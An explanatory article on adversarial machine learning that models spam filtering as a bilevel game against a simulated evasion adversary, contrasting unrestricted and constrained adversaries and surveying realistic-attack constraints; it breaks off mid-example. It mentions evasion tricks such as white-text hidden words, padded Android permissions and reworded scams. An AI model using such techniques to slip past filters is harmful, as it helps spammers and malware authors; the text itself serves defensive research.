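# Limits on how far a modelled adversary may change its data

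## The game between a learner and an adversary who changes data

Most methods for training prediction models assume that future data will come from the same source as the past examples. Adversarial machine learning studies cases where this assumption fails because somebody gains by changing the data. For example, spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to catch them, and card fraudsters adjust the amounts they charge. One defence is to simulate, during training, an adversary who alters some of the data to fool the model, and to choose the model that performs best against it. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated adversary resembles a real one. A real spammer's email still has to sell something, but a simulated spammer will produce any list of numbers that gets past the filter unless the simulation limits how far the data may change. How to set such limits, and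 whether they help, depends on the details of the game between the learner and the adversary.

### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, uses "poisoning" for attacks that interfere with a model's training, for instance by inserting false examples or altering labels. It uses "evasion" for attacks that change the inputs a model receives after training.

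An adversary can evade a filter with a very small change to its data. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a standard spam filter and then added a single word, common in legitimate mail, to the spam messages. The filter's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. The share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, though this varied widely between repetitions. Its errors on legitimate mail stayed the same because the attacker had not changed those messages.

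The models discussed here concern evasion, where the attack comes after deployment. To prepare for it, the learner, meaning the player who trains the model, deliberately adds the simulated adversary's changed messages to the training data and labels them correctly. These additions therefore don't corrupt the training data.

The game-theoretic treatment goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which pitted a spam filter against an adversary able to edit spam but not legitimate mail. Each edit carries a penalty, and the adversary stops when the penalty exceeds the gain, much as a spammer stops before the email no longer helps to sell the product. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) fixed the order of moves, with the filter first, and penalised the adversary for the distance it moves its data. A group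 led from the University of Southampton then built on this design. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and left the adversary without limits. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) restored limits as a hard constraint on how similar the changed data must stay to the original. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) applied that constraint to the prediction of quantities such as house prices. Most of the notation below comes from the 2025 classification model.

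### A spam filter with two features

A filter works on numbers, so the first step is to turn each message into a list of numbers, called its features. A simple scheme has one feature per word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if not. A more recent scheme uses an embedding, a vector that a language model computes to represent the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions, but a single number in a vector usually has no identifiable meaning. In their 2025 spam experiments, Benfield and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each email into a vector of 512 numbers.

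The filter multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With x for the features and w for the weights, the sum is the score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … (many filters also add a constant, the intercept). The sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the message is spam:

σ(w, x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. High scores push it towards 1, and very negative scores push it towards 0.

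Suppose a filter has two features, weights w = (1, 1) and no intercept, and it receives a spam message x⁰ = (2, 0). The features can be thought of as coordinates of a small embedding, so they may be negative. The message scores 2, which gives a spam probability of 0.88, so the filter blocks it. The adversary starts from this real message and will try to disguise it.

Training needs a measure of error. The usual one for this kind of filter is the logistic loss, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and log is the natural logarithm:

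L(σ, y) = −y log σ − (1 − y) log(1 − σ)

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given message. For a spam message the loss is −log σ, which is 0.13 for x⁰. If the filter had given the same message a spam probability of 0.12, the loss would have been 2.13, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Ordinary training finds the weights with the smallest total loss over the training messages.

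### What each player wants

The learner moves first and the adversary second. In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a game with this structure, in which one firm, the leader, sets its output knowing how a second firm, the follower, will react. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, calculates that if the firms have equal costs, the leader earns 12.5% more and the follower 44% less than in a game where neither anticipates the other.

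In spam filtering, the learner moves first because, as Benfield and colleagues argued in 2024, the filter is already running when the spammer starts to edit messages, and the spammer may be able to observe what it catches. Some earlier models let the adversary move first. Brückner and Scheffer objected that the spammer would then disclose how future mail will differ before the learner has trained anything. They also doubted models with simultaneous moves, because the solution of such a game guarantees the learner nothing once the adversary can probe the filter.

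The learner keeps n messages D₁, …, Dₙ fixed, with labels γ₁, …, γₙ. It hands m further messages to the simulated adversary, who turns them into X₁, …, Xₘ. The learner wants a small total loss on both groups:

F(w, X) = Σᵢ L(σ(w, Dᵢ), γᵢ) + Σᵢ L(σ(w, Xᵢ), yᵢ)

The labels yᵢ in the second sum are the true ones, and they stay the same whatever the adversary does to the message. Spam rewritten to look like an order confirmation is still spam, and letting it through should add to the learner's loss. The house-price model of Benfield and colleagues treats labels the same way. An owner whose house stands 4 km from the station tells the surveyor that it is closer, hoping for a higher valuation. The label remains the price of the house as it really is, and the learner's error is measured against that price. This rule assumes that the changed data still deserve the old label. If the adversary edits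 a message until nothing of the offer is left, the learner is still penalised for failing to call the result spam.

The adversary wants the filter to be wrong about its own messages and has no interest in the others. Its objective f(w, X) = Σᵢ ℓ(σ(w, Xᵢ), yᵢ) uses the logistic loss with the label flipped, so for a spam message it pays −log(1 − σ). Here are both losses for the starting point and for three possible rewrites, with the weights still at (1, 1):

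| Message | Score | Spam probability | Learner's loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (0, −2) | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.13 |

One player's gain hurts the other, but their losses don't add up to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer thought this was appropriate, because a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which conflicts with the email provider's aim but is not its exact opposite.

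### The bilevel program

Once the learner has fixed w, the adversary faces an ordinary optimisation problem. Write S(w) for the set of its best choices, the best-response set. The learner's problem is then

min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem (the upper level) that contains another player's optimisation problem (the lower level) as a constraint. The lower level determines how the adversary would respond to each candidate w, and the upper level selects the w that gives the learner the lowest loss after that response.

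Suppose, to keep things small, that the adversary can choose only among the four messages in the table. Against w = (1, 1) it picks (0, −2), at a cost to the learner of 2.13. Against w = (1, 0), a filter that ignores the second feature, the same message again scores lowest, but its score is now 0 and the cost only 0.69. On the unedited message the two filters are equally good, since both give x⁰ a score of 2. Ordinary training on that message alone would have no reason to prefer either, and the bilevel program prefers the second. (The fixed messages also count in the full problem, and might tip the choice back.)

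To solve the program, the learner has to know what the adversary wants and what it can do. Rios Insua and colleagues regard this as the weak point of the game-theoretic approach as a whole, because real attackers hide such information. Dalvi and colleagues had already conceded that each side would at best have a rough guess of the other's parameters. Salas offers a reading that weakens the objection somewhat, in which a bilevel program need not describe a game and can be the leader's problem alone, with the lower level as the leader's model of how the follower reacts. On that reading, the adversary in the program is an estimate that may be inaccurate.

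### When the adversary has several best choices

The inner "max" is there because S(w) may contain more than one response. If the adversary is indifferent between them, the program must specify which one it takes, or the learner's objective is undefined. The optimistic reading assumes the adversary takes the response that is best for the learner, while the pessimistic reading, which the program above adopts, assumes it takes the worst.

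Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, both illustrate the problem with a leader who picks a number x and a follower who picks y between 0 and 1. In Schmidt's version, the leader tries to minimize x² + y and the follower tries to minimize −xy. The follower picks y = 1 when x is positive and y = 0 when x is negative, and every y is equally good when x = 0. An optimistic leader chooses x = 0 and expects y = 0, which makes x² + y equal 0. A pessimistic leader expects y = 1 at x = 0, which gives 1, and so does better with a slightly negative x. Choosing x = −0.1 gives 0.01, and x = −0.01 gives 0.0001. The leader can always improve by moving x closer to 0 but can't reach 0 itself without the value jumping to 1, so the pessimistic problem has no exact solution. Pessimistic problems are also harder to compute in general. *A Review of Bilevel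 Optimization* (2025) describes the pessimistic problem as in effect a three-level task, because the solver must also search among the follower's best responses for the one that is worst for the leader.

The Southampton papers accept the extra difficulty because a spammer has no reason to help the filter. The 2024 paper allows that optimism may suit some models of poisoning, where the learner is the follower and does not aim to harm the attacker.

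How much the choice matters depends on the two losses. In the running example, both losses depend on a message only through its score, so messages with equal scores, such as (1, −1) and (2, −2), are equally good for the adversary and give the learner the same loss. The optimistic and pessimistic values of a given w are therefore equal. They differ if the spammer cares only about getting through, which here means scoring below 0. A message scoring −0.1 and one scoring −3 are then equally good for the spammer, but the learner loses 0.74 on the first and 3.05 on the second.

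Pessimism in this sense is a rule for breaking ties. The adversary pursues its own aim first and harms the learner only where doing so does not set back that aim. Brückner and Scheffer use the word in a stronger sense when they call older worst-case models overly pessimistic. In those models, the adversary's whole aim is to maximise the learner's loss.

### Where a limit enters

A limit on the adversary goes inside its own problem, as a lower-level constraint:

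S(w) = argmin over X of f(w, X), subject to g(X) ≤ 0

The function g has one component for each of the adversary's messages. A component is zero or negative when the changed message is acceptable and positive when it isn't. It might measure how far the message has moved beyond a maximum distance from its starting point, or how far its similarity to that point has fallen below a minimum. The changed messages that pass make up the feasible set. If g rules out (0, −2) in the four-message game, the adversary's best reply to w = (1, 1) becomes (1, −1), and the learner's cost falls from 2.13 to 0.69. The weights are unchanged, so the drop comes only from the change in the learner's model of the adversary.

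It matters whether a constraint is placed in the leader's problem or the follower's. Schmidt gives an example in which the leader wants the smallest x ≥ 0 for which the follower's y is at least 0.5x + 1, and the follower picks the smallest y that is at least 0.5 and at least 2x − 2. The leader has to go up to x = 2 before the follower's choice is large enough. Changing "at least 0.5" to "at least 1" in the follower's problem moves the solution to x = 0, even though the leader's condition already implies that y is at least 1. This is because the follower now picks y = 1 when x = 0, which satisfies the leader's condition. Similarly, for the spam filter, a similarity condition in the learner's problem would leave the adversary as free as before, and would only forbid the learner any weights that provoke a nonsensical reply.

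## What goes wrong when the adversary has no limits

An unrestricted adversary is a modelled adversary with neither a constraint on its changes nor a cost for them. In the bilevel program, this means dropping the condition g(X) ≤ 0, so that the adversary has only its loss to consider. In their 2025 classification paper, Benfield and colleagues argue that training against such an adversary can make a filter worse on real mail. Their argument has four steps:

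1. The adversary's loss depends only on how the filter scores its messages.
2. Whether a message still serves the spammer's purpose has no effect on that loss.
3. The message with the lowest loss may therefore have no use to a spammer.
4. The learner nevertheless adds this message to the training data as spam and adjusts the filter to catch it.

The loss formula alone establishes what the adversary is optimizing for, but the filter and the data determine whether its best message is meaningless and how much harm training on that message causes.

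### A scam email and a string of letters

Benfield and colleagues illustrate the problem with two emails. One is an order confirmation with a tracking link, and the other is a scam that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". They used BERT to turn each email into a vector of 128 numbers and trained a filter to tell the two apart. They then tried replacing the scam, first with a rewording, "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it", and then with a string of random letters.

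| Replacement | Cosine similarity to the scam | Adversary's loss | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded scam | 0.992 | 0.869 | 0.58 |
| Random letters | 0.735 | 0.443 | 0.36 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, and equals 1 when they point the same way. The spam probabilities follow from the paper's formula for the adversary's loss, −log(1 − σ), though the paper doesn't state them. An unrestricted adversary would send the random letters because they have the lower loss, but a real spammer wouldn't, since nobody would reply to them with a password. A minimum similarity of 0.9 would rule out the letters and still allow the rewording.

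The paper says the reworded scam evades the filter, but a probability of 0.58 is above the usual cut-off of one half, so a filter using that cut-off would block the rewording and let only the letters through. The example shows that the loss can favour nonsense, but not how often it does. The filter was trained on only two emails, so its output for a text unlike either is largely accidental.

Unlimited freedom to change the data does no harm in some applications. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second model, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The aim is realistic images, so the generator has succeeded if the second model always classifies its images as real. Benfield and colleagues point out that spam is different, because a spam email identical to a legitimate one has lost its message. A phishing email can copy a bank's layout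 and wording exactly, but it still needs the link to the false site.

### Why there may be no best reply

In the two-feature example, with w = (1, 1) and x⁰ = (2, 0), suppose the adversary may pick any pair of numbers instead of one of four messages. The score falls fastest in the direction −w. After t steps of −w, the message is (2 − t, −t), its score is 2 − 2t, and the adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(2−2t)).

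| Steps | Message | Score | Adversary's loss | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | (0, −2) | −2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | (−3, −5) | −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |
| 10 | (−8, −10) | −18 | 0.00000002 | 18.00 |

Each step lowers the adversary's loss a little further, but the loss never reaches 0. No message is therefore best, so the best-response set S(w) is empty. The learner's problem depends on the worst message in that set, so it has no defined value. Meanwhile, the learner's loss grows without bound.

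The same thing happens for every filter with at least one nonzero weight. The exception is w = (0, 0), which gives every message a spam probability of one half. The learner's loss is then 0.69 whatever the message, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one message over another. Taken literally, the game has a defined outcome only if the filter's output does not depend on the email's content.

A numerical solver will still return an answer. Solvers typically stop where the loss is nearly flat, and this loss gets flatter the further the message moves. The solver will therefore stop at some distant message, which depends on its starting point and how strict its stopping rule is.

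The missing optimum also affects a proof in the 2025 classification paper. Benfield and colleagues start from an optimum of the unrestricted problem to show that the adversary can have several equally good choices. No such optimum exists with the logistic loss and features that can vary freely.

A best reply does exist in the house-price model, where the adversary aims for a valuation z and has the loss (w·x − z)². Any description of the house that produces exactly z has a loss of 0, so there are infinitely many best replies. Suppose a surveyor values homes, in thousands of pounds, at 600 − 30 × (kilometres to the station) + 2 × (floor area in square metres). A flat of 50 square metres that is 4 km from the station is then worth 580. An owner who wants 640 can claim that the flat is 2 km from the station, that its area is 80 square metres, or that its distance is −10 km and its area is −130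 square metres. All three claims have a loss of 0, so the unrestricted model doesn't rank the two believable ones above the impossible one. The pessimistic rule for breaking ties doesn't help either, because the learner's loss is the same for all three.

In a less extreme case from Benfield and colleagues, an unrestricted owner who wants the highest price will claim the house is next to the station, which a surveyor can easily see is false. A smaller lie might go unnoticed, so it is a better guide to what real owners do.

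### Nonsense with a spam label

After the adversary changes the data, the learner trains on it with the original labels. If a change alters what an image shows, the original label may no longer fit. The share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one is called label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) studied how keeping the original labels affects image classifiers in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*.

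Suppose a set of identical images all clearly belong to one class, and the adversary makes them slightly ambiguous, so that each now has a 10% chance of belonging to another class. If the learner keeps the old labels, about 10% of them will be wrong. A change that looks minor in any single image can therefore add a lot of noise to the training set.

Dong and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the noise. Its leading term is (ε/2)(1 − q)k, where ε is the distance the adversary moves each image, q is the average probability that an original label is right, and k is a positive number that depends on how the true class probabilities vary between images. The bound rises with ε when ε is small. It also subtracts a term that grows with ε², so it isn't useful for the very large changes an unrestricted adversary makes.

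Their experiments suggest that the direction of a change matters more than its size. They took 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, altered them adversarially and trained a model on them in the ordinary way. With changes of size 16/255, the model overfitted, meaning its error on new images rose as training went on. It didn't overfit on the unaltered photographs, or on photographs with random noise of size 80/255. Random noise rarely turns one class into another, whereas an adversary's changes push the image towards a different class.

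Even an adversary with a tight limit can make a label wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The researchers' best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629, and the team used their answers to class 727 images as invalid, meaning that the original class was no longer recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the three people made the same wrong choice as the model. The proportion may be lower for attacks in general, because these images had defeated an unusually robust model. But training a model on these images with their original labels would teach it to disagree with people.

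Suppose the solver leaves one of the adversary's spam messages at (0, −2), and the learner also has a legitimate message with the same features. The filter has to give both the same spam probability. If these were the only two messages, a probability of 0.5 would minimize the learner's loss. With three such spam messages and one legitimate one, the best probability is 0.75, and the filter blocks the legitimate message. The harm therefore depends on how many messages the adversary controls as well as how far it moves them.

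The random letters fit this account less well. Many people would call an email of random letters spam, in which case its label is correct. The problem is then that the learner fits a message that nobody sends. This can also move the filter's weights away from those that work best on real mail, but correcting labels would not fix it.

### An adversary that generates word lists

In Benfield and colleagues' 2024 model, the adversary is unrestricted in practice. The model has one feature for each of the 1,000 most common words in the training data after removing words such as "the". Their solution method needs continuous variables, so the adversary controls how often each word appears and then samples messages, rather than inserting or deleting words directly.

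Each word has a parameter β, the share of messages that lack it. Before the game starts, the model draws a random number z between 0 and 1 for each word in each message. The word is absent if z is at most β and present otherwise. If β is 0.7, for example, the word appears in about 30% of messages. The jump from absent to present has no useful derivative, so Benfield and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve:

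t(z, α, β) = (tanh(α(z − β)) + 1) / 2

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so t rises from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply. With β = 0.7 and z = 0.8, an α of 100 makes t almost exactly 1, which means the word is present. An α of 1 makes t 0.55, which corresponds to no actual text. In the experiments, α starts at 1,000. The adversary may set α and β to any values for every word.

The adversary's objective is the logistic loss with the label flipped, plus a term μ‖w‖², which penalises large filter weights. This term depends only on the learner's weights, so it stays the same whatever the adversary does and does not limit how the adversary changes the messages.

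In this model, the score has a lower bound because every feature lies between 0 and 1. (Strictly speaking, there is no exact optimum, since tanh never reaches −1 or 1, but the messages approach a definite limit.) The score is lowest when the message includes every word with a negative weight and no word with a positive one. Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of 2, "click" 1, "meeting" −1 and "thanks" −1.5. The adversary's best message is then "meeting thanks", with a score of −2.5 and a spam probability of 0.08. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the best message is a long list of words typical of legitimate mail, with no offer in it.

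The generator also draws each word independently, so even realistic word frequencies can produce odd messages. If half of all spam advertises pills and the other half advertises watches, about a quarter of the generated messages will mention both and another quarter will mention neither.

Benfield and colleagues tested the model on emails from 1993 to 2007 and on genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. For each dataset, they trained on the earliest 2,000 items and tested on later years. On the emails, the filters were generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years. On the reviews, they were worse or no better in 2004 and 2005 and better afterwards. Benfield and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulated data resemble later attacks more than early ones. An unrestricted adversary can therefore be useful, and in the later years the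 best versions of the model matched or beat Brückner and Scheffer's, which penalises changes to the data.

The results depended heavily on the starting values of β. The most reliable remedy was to set them from the word frequencies in a random sample of real messages, so that the adversary began by modifying existing data. Even then, performance varied with the sample. A solver that searches step by step often stops near where it started, so starting from real data may act as an informal limit on movement, even though it doesn't restrict where the adversary may end up. But this doesn't clearly show that limits help, because a problem with many local solutions would be sensitive to its starting point anyway.

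The amount of simulated data also affected how well the filters worked. Benfield and colleagues let the adversary add messages equal to between 5% and 25% of the number of spam emails or fake reviews in the training set. The filters did best at 5% or 7.5%. They did worst at 25% for emails in every year except 2003, and at 20% for reviews in every year except 2004. Benfield and colleagues conclude that a larger share gives the adversary so much influence that the data no longer reflect reality.

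A lack of limits may not be the whole reason. Benfield and colleagues limited the adversary in their regression experiments, and the error was still lowest when the adversary controlled only one or two examples. With many more, the error rose back to roughly that of ordinary regression.

### Whether it is safer to prepare for the worst

A defender might still prefer to model an unrestricted adversary, because nobody knows exactly what real attackers will do, and an adversary that can do anything can also do whatever they do. If a spam filter's loss stays below some level for every possible message, it stays below that level for every message a real spammer might send.

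This reasoning is valid, but the guarantee may be of little use. In the two-feature example, no filter with a nonzero weight has a finite guarantee, because the adversary can always make the learner's loss larger. The filter with the best guarantee gives every email a spam probability of one half. A fixed vocabulary makes the guarantee finite, but the worst case may still be a word list that no spammer would send.

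In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) say that worst-case planning is justified if the learner knows both players' costs and those costs are directly opposed. Otherwise, they call it "overly pessimistic". A spammer can also be harmed by its own changes, for instance when a change distorts the information that the email is supposed to deliver.

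The unrestricted model doesn't penalise the adversary for changing its data. With the flipped logistic loss, any change to a message that lowers the adversary's loss raises the learner's, so the two players rank possible messages in opposite orders even though the game isn't zero-sum. When the adversary can change each message independently, its best choice for each is also the worst one for the learner. A real spammer differs from this worst case mainly in wanting the message to survive the changes, which the unrestricted model leaves out.

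Benfield and colleagues argue, against the worst-case view, that overestimating the adversary makes the filter less accurate on real data. Their 2024 results support this for the early years, when the filters often did worse than ordinary ones, but the later gains are evidence against it. A provider who retrains a filter every few months would benefit less from those gains than one who leaves it in place for years.

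In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones. They used text, network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and Windows malware. For text, the unrealistic attack replaced characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one swapped words for synonyms. For botnets, the unrealistic attack ignored rules that real traffic has to obey, such as the fixed relation between total bytes, connections and bytes per connection. For malware, the unrealistic attack changed only the numbers that the detector sees, while the realistic one altered program files, and the researchers checked that the files still worked. The table gives the share of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

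| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (one of three datasets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic attacks protected models fully against realistic ones for botnets, partially for text and almost not at all for malware. Using four times as many unrealistic malware examples made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the direction in which each attack changes the features. In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks changed them in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. For malware it was 0.39, and the realistic attack also moved the data much further. An unrealistic attack is therefore not necessarily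 stronger than a realistic one, and training against it may not protect a model from the realistic one.

These experiments don't test an unrestricted adversary directly, because some of the unrealistic attacks had limits on size. They also only weakly support the claim that training on unrealistic attacks reduces accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered data fell by about four percentage points for offensive tweets and barely changed for film reviews. Training the malware detector on the unrealistic attack in the table didn't reduce its accuracy on unaltered files, but it added almost no protection.

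## Four meanings of a plausible input

In their malware experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted an attack as realistic only if the altered file still worked. Benfield and colleagues expect changed data to be realistic if it stays similar to the original. These are different requirements, and "plausible" can stand for either of them or for two others:

1. The changed input is close to the original, by some measure of distance or similarity.
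2. It still serves the attacker's purpose and keeps its true label.
3. It could exist as a real object, such as a program that runs or a loan record whose totals agree.
4. It looks ordinary to an observer.

An input can be plausible in some of these senses but not in others. The first two cases below start from the scam email quoted earlier, which tells the reader to click a link to recover an account.

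| Changed input | Close | Serves its purpose, keeps its label | Possible | Ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scam with "do not" inserted before "click here" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The scam rewritten from scratch as a parcel notice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spam replaced by a word-for-word copy of an order confirmation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A film review with "poorly" misspelt as "pKorly" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
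| A loan record with monthly income above annual income | Yes | Label only | No | Depends on the check |

Inserting two words turns the scam into a warning against scams. Training on that warning with the old label teaches the filter to block warnings. The parcel notice shares almost no words with the original, but it can be used to steal the same password. It is far from the original by a count of changed words, while an embedding that reflects meaning might place it closer.

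In the loan record, an applicant with no income has 0 in both income fields. Changing the monthly figure to 50 and leaving the annual one at 0 is a tiny change, but nobody can have those two incomes. A clerk would notice the problem only by comparing the two fields.

An input must be possible to be useful to an attacker. A simulation still needs to check possibility and usefulness separately, because the adversary can leave every feature that matters to its purpose unchanged but break a rule elsewhere in the record.

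Small changes can also alter what a record means. Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), gives the example of a credit application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Whether the old label still fits depends on how the change came about. An applicant who lies about having a job is as likely to default as before, but one who finds a job may be more likely to repay.

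### What real attackers have to preserve

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which restrictions real attackers face. They distinguished five degrees of freedom an attacker might have and looked for a believable example of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that people cannot tell it from the original | None found |
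| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a boxing match and crops the picture to escape a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks or sounds real to a person | A harmless-sounding recording gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries a particular content or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

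People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so the pirate doesn't need a copy that looks identical to the original. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker had to make changes that nobody could see, though they grant that a less visible attack may go undetected for longer. They describe their cases as sketches rather than full security analyses.

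They complained that well over fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed something close to the first row. In those papers, the attacker receives a random example and may move it by at most a distance ε. Gilmer and colleagues object that distance is a poor measure even of what people can see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it counts as a large move because it changes nearly every pixel value. Two images can also be equally far from an original even though one looks almost the same and the other is badly distorted. And an attacker often has an easier option than a subtle change, such as knocking over a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it.

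Spammers belong in the fourth row. They can write a message from scratch, and some put the whole advertisement into an image designed to get past the filter. They have no obvious starting point x⁰ unless they need to get one particular message through. This is a fair objection to any limit on movement. Such a limit rules out the parcel notice, which a real scammer might well send, and may allow the scam with "do not" in it.

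The learner still has a reason to use a starting point. There is no formula for "still sells something" or "still steals the password", but a real spam message already has that property, and messages near it often keep it. The limit therefore substitutes for a requirement that the learner can't write down. In some cases it will allow messages that fail the requirement, and in others it will exclude messages that meet it.

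### Changing the object instead of its features

The adversary in Benfield and colleagues' spam model edits the vectors that represent emails rather than the emails. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains such vectors, from the problem space, which contains the emails, programs or images themselves. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z).

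For images, the difference hardly matters, because an attacker who wants a different pixel value can usually just set it. Programs are harder because two programs can have the same features, and some lists of features belong to no program, so φ has no general inverse. Text embeddings raise the same difficulty, since a vector very close to that of a scam email might not be the vector of any text.

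Pierazzi and colleagues therefore put their conditions on the object. An attack has to specify four things:

- Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. A malware author might only add code, for example, because removing any could break the program.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests, such as whether both programs give the same output for the same input.
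- Plausibility, in their narrower use of the word, means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one. This often needs human judges, and Dyrmishi, for instance, asked 378 people about altered texts.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever cleaning takes place before classification.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors shows why the last condition matters. It left the malicious code untouched and added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions. But a defender can undo the attack by detecting and deleting permissions that the app never uses. Similarly, a spammer may hide friendly words in white text on a white background. The message may be close to the original, useful, possible and ordinary-looking, and still fail if the defender removes the hidden words before the classifier receives them.

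None of the four conditions limits distance. Pierazzi and colleagues consider a maximum change in feature space less relevant when the attacker modifies real objects, because an attacker can add a lot of harmless code to a program without changing what it does.

When an attacker modifies a real object, the modification can also change features the attacker didn't mean to change, called side-effect features. Suppose a detector adds up weights, and a high score means malware. The attacker wants to add a function call that is common in harmless apps and has a weight of −1. The call needs a permission with a weight of 0.4 and a software library with a weight of 0.1, so the real app's score falls by 0.5 instead of 1. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the vector of side effects, the app ends up at x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Side effects can also happen to lower the score, but they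 can't take the attacker past the best result in feature space as long as the feature-space rules hold for every real object.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object can succeed only if some attack in feature space succeeds under the feature-space rules. They also prove that the real-object attack is certain to succeed if such a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can produce every feature change those rules allow. This second condition is realistic for images but rarely for software.

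The first result is useful to a learner who simulates the adversary in feature space. If the simulation enforces only rules that every real object obeys, it may overestimate what the attacker can do, but it can't leave out a real attack. A simulation that enforces a movement budget can miss real attacks, because real attackers don't have to stay within the budget.

### Rules between the columns of a table

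Rules that every real object obeys are easiest to write down for tables of data. For example, a record of network traffic contains packet counts and byte counts, and the packet counts restrict what the byte counts can be. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack which limits only the size of each change can break this rule and produce a record that real traffic could not generate.

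Attacks designed for images can produce much less plausible data when applied to tables. Tables usually store a category, such as the state of a network connection, as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, so the columns must sum to 1. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an image attack altered such columns without restriction, and some values reached 247,739. A version of the attack with rules for tables kept the categories valid and took little extra time.

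In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues define a small language for such rules. It covers limits on a single feature, lists of allowed values, and equations and inequalities between features. In one of Dyrmishi's examples, the average number of transactions per month can't exceed the total number. Each rule has a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it.

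| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | The difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| a is one of several allowed values | The distance from a to the nearest allowed value |
| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

The last row also covers if-then rules. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a medical dataset in which anyone who smokes more than zero packs a day must have a 1 in the smoker column. In other words, either the number of packs is zero or the smoker column is 1. A record with half a pack a day and a 0 for smoker misses the first option by 0.5 and the second by 1, so its penalty is the smaller of the two, 0.5.

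The sum of the penalties measures how far the whole record is from being valid. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) squares the violations before adding them, which gives large ones more weight.

The quality of the result depends on the list of rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 38 enforced basic structure such as types and ranges, and 33 accounted for which features an attacker can change. Only 13 did both and also enforced relationships between features. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lets the attacker alter every feature and lists this among its limitations.

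### One loan record

Simonetto and colleagues tested their rules on data from Lending Club, a US lender. They found ten relationships between features, seven of them non-linear. One gives the monthly instalment I in terms of the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:
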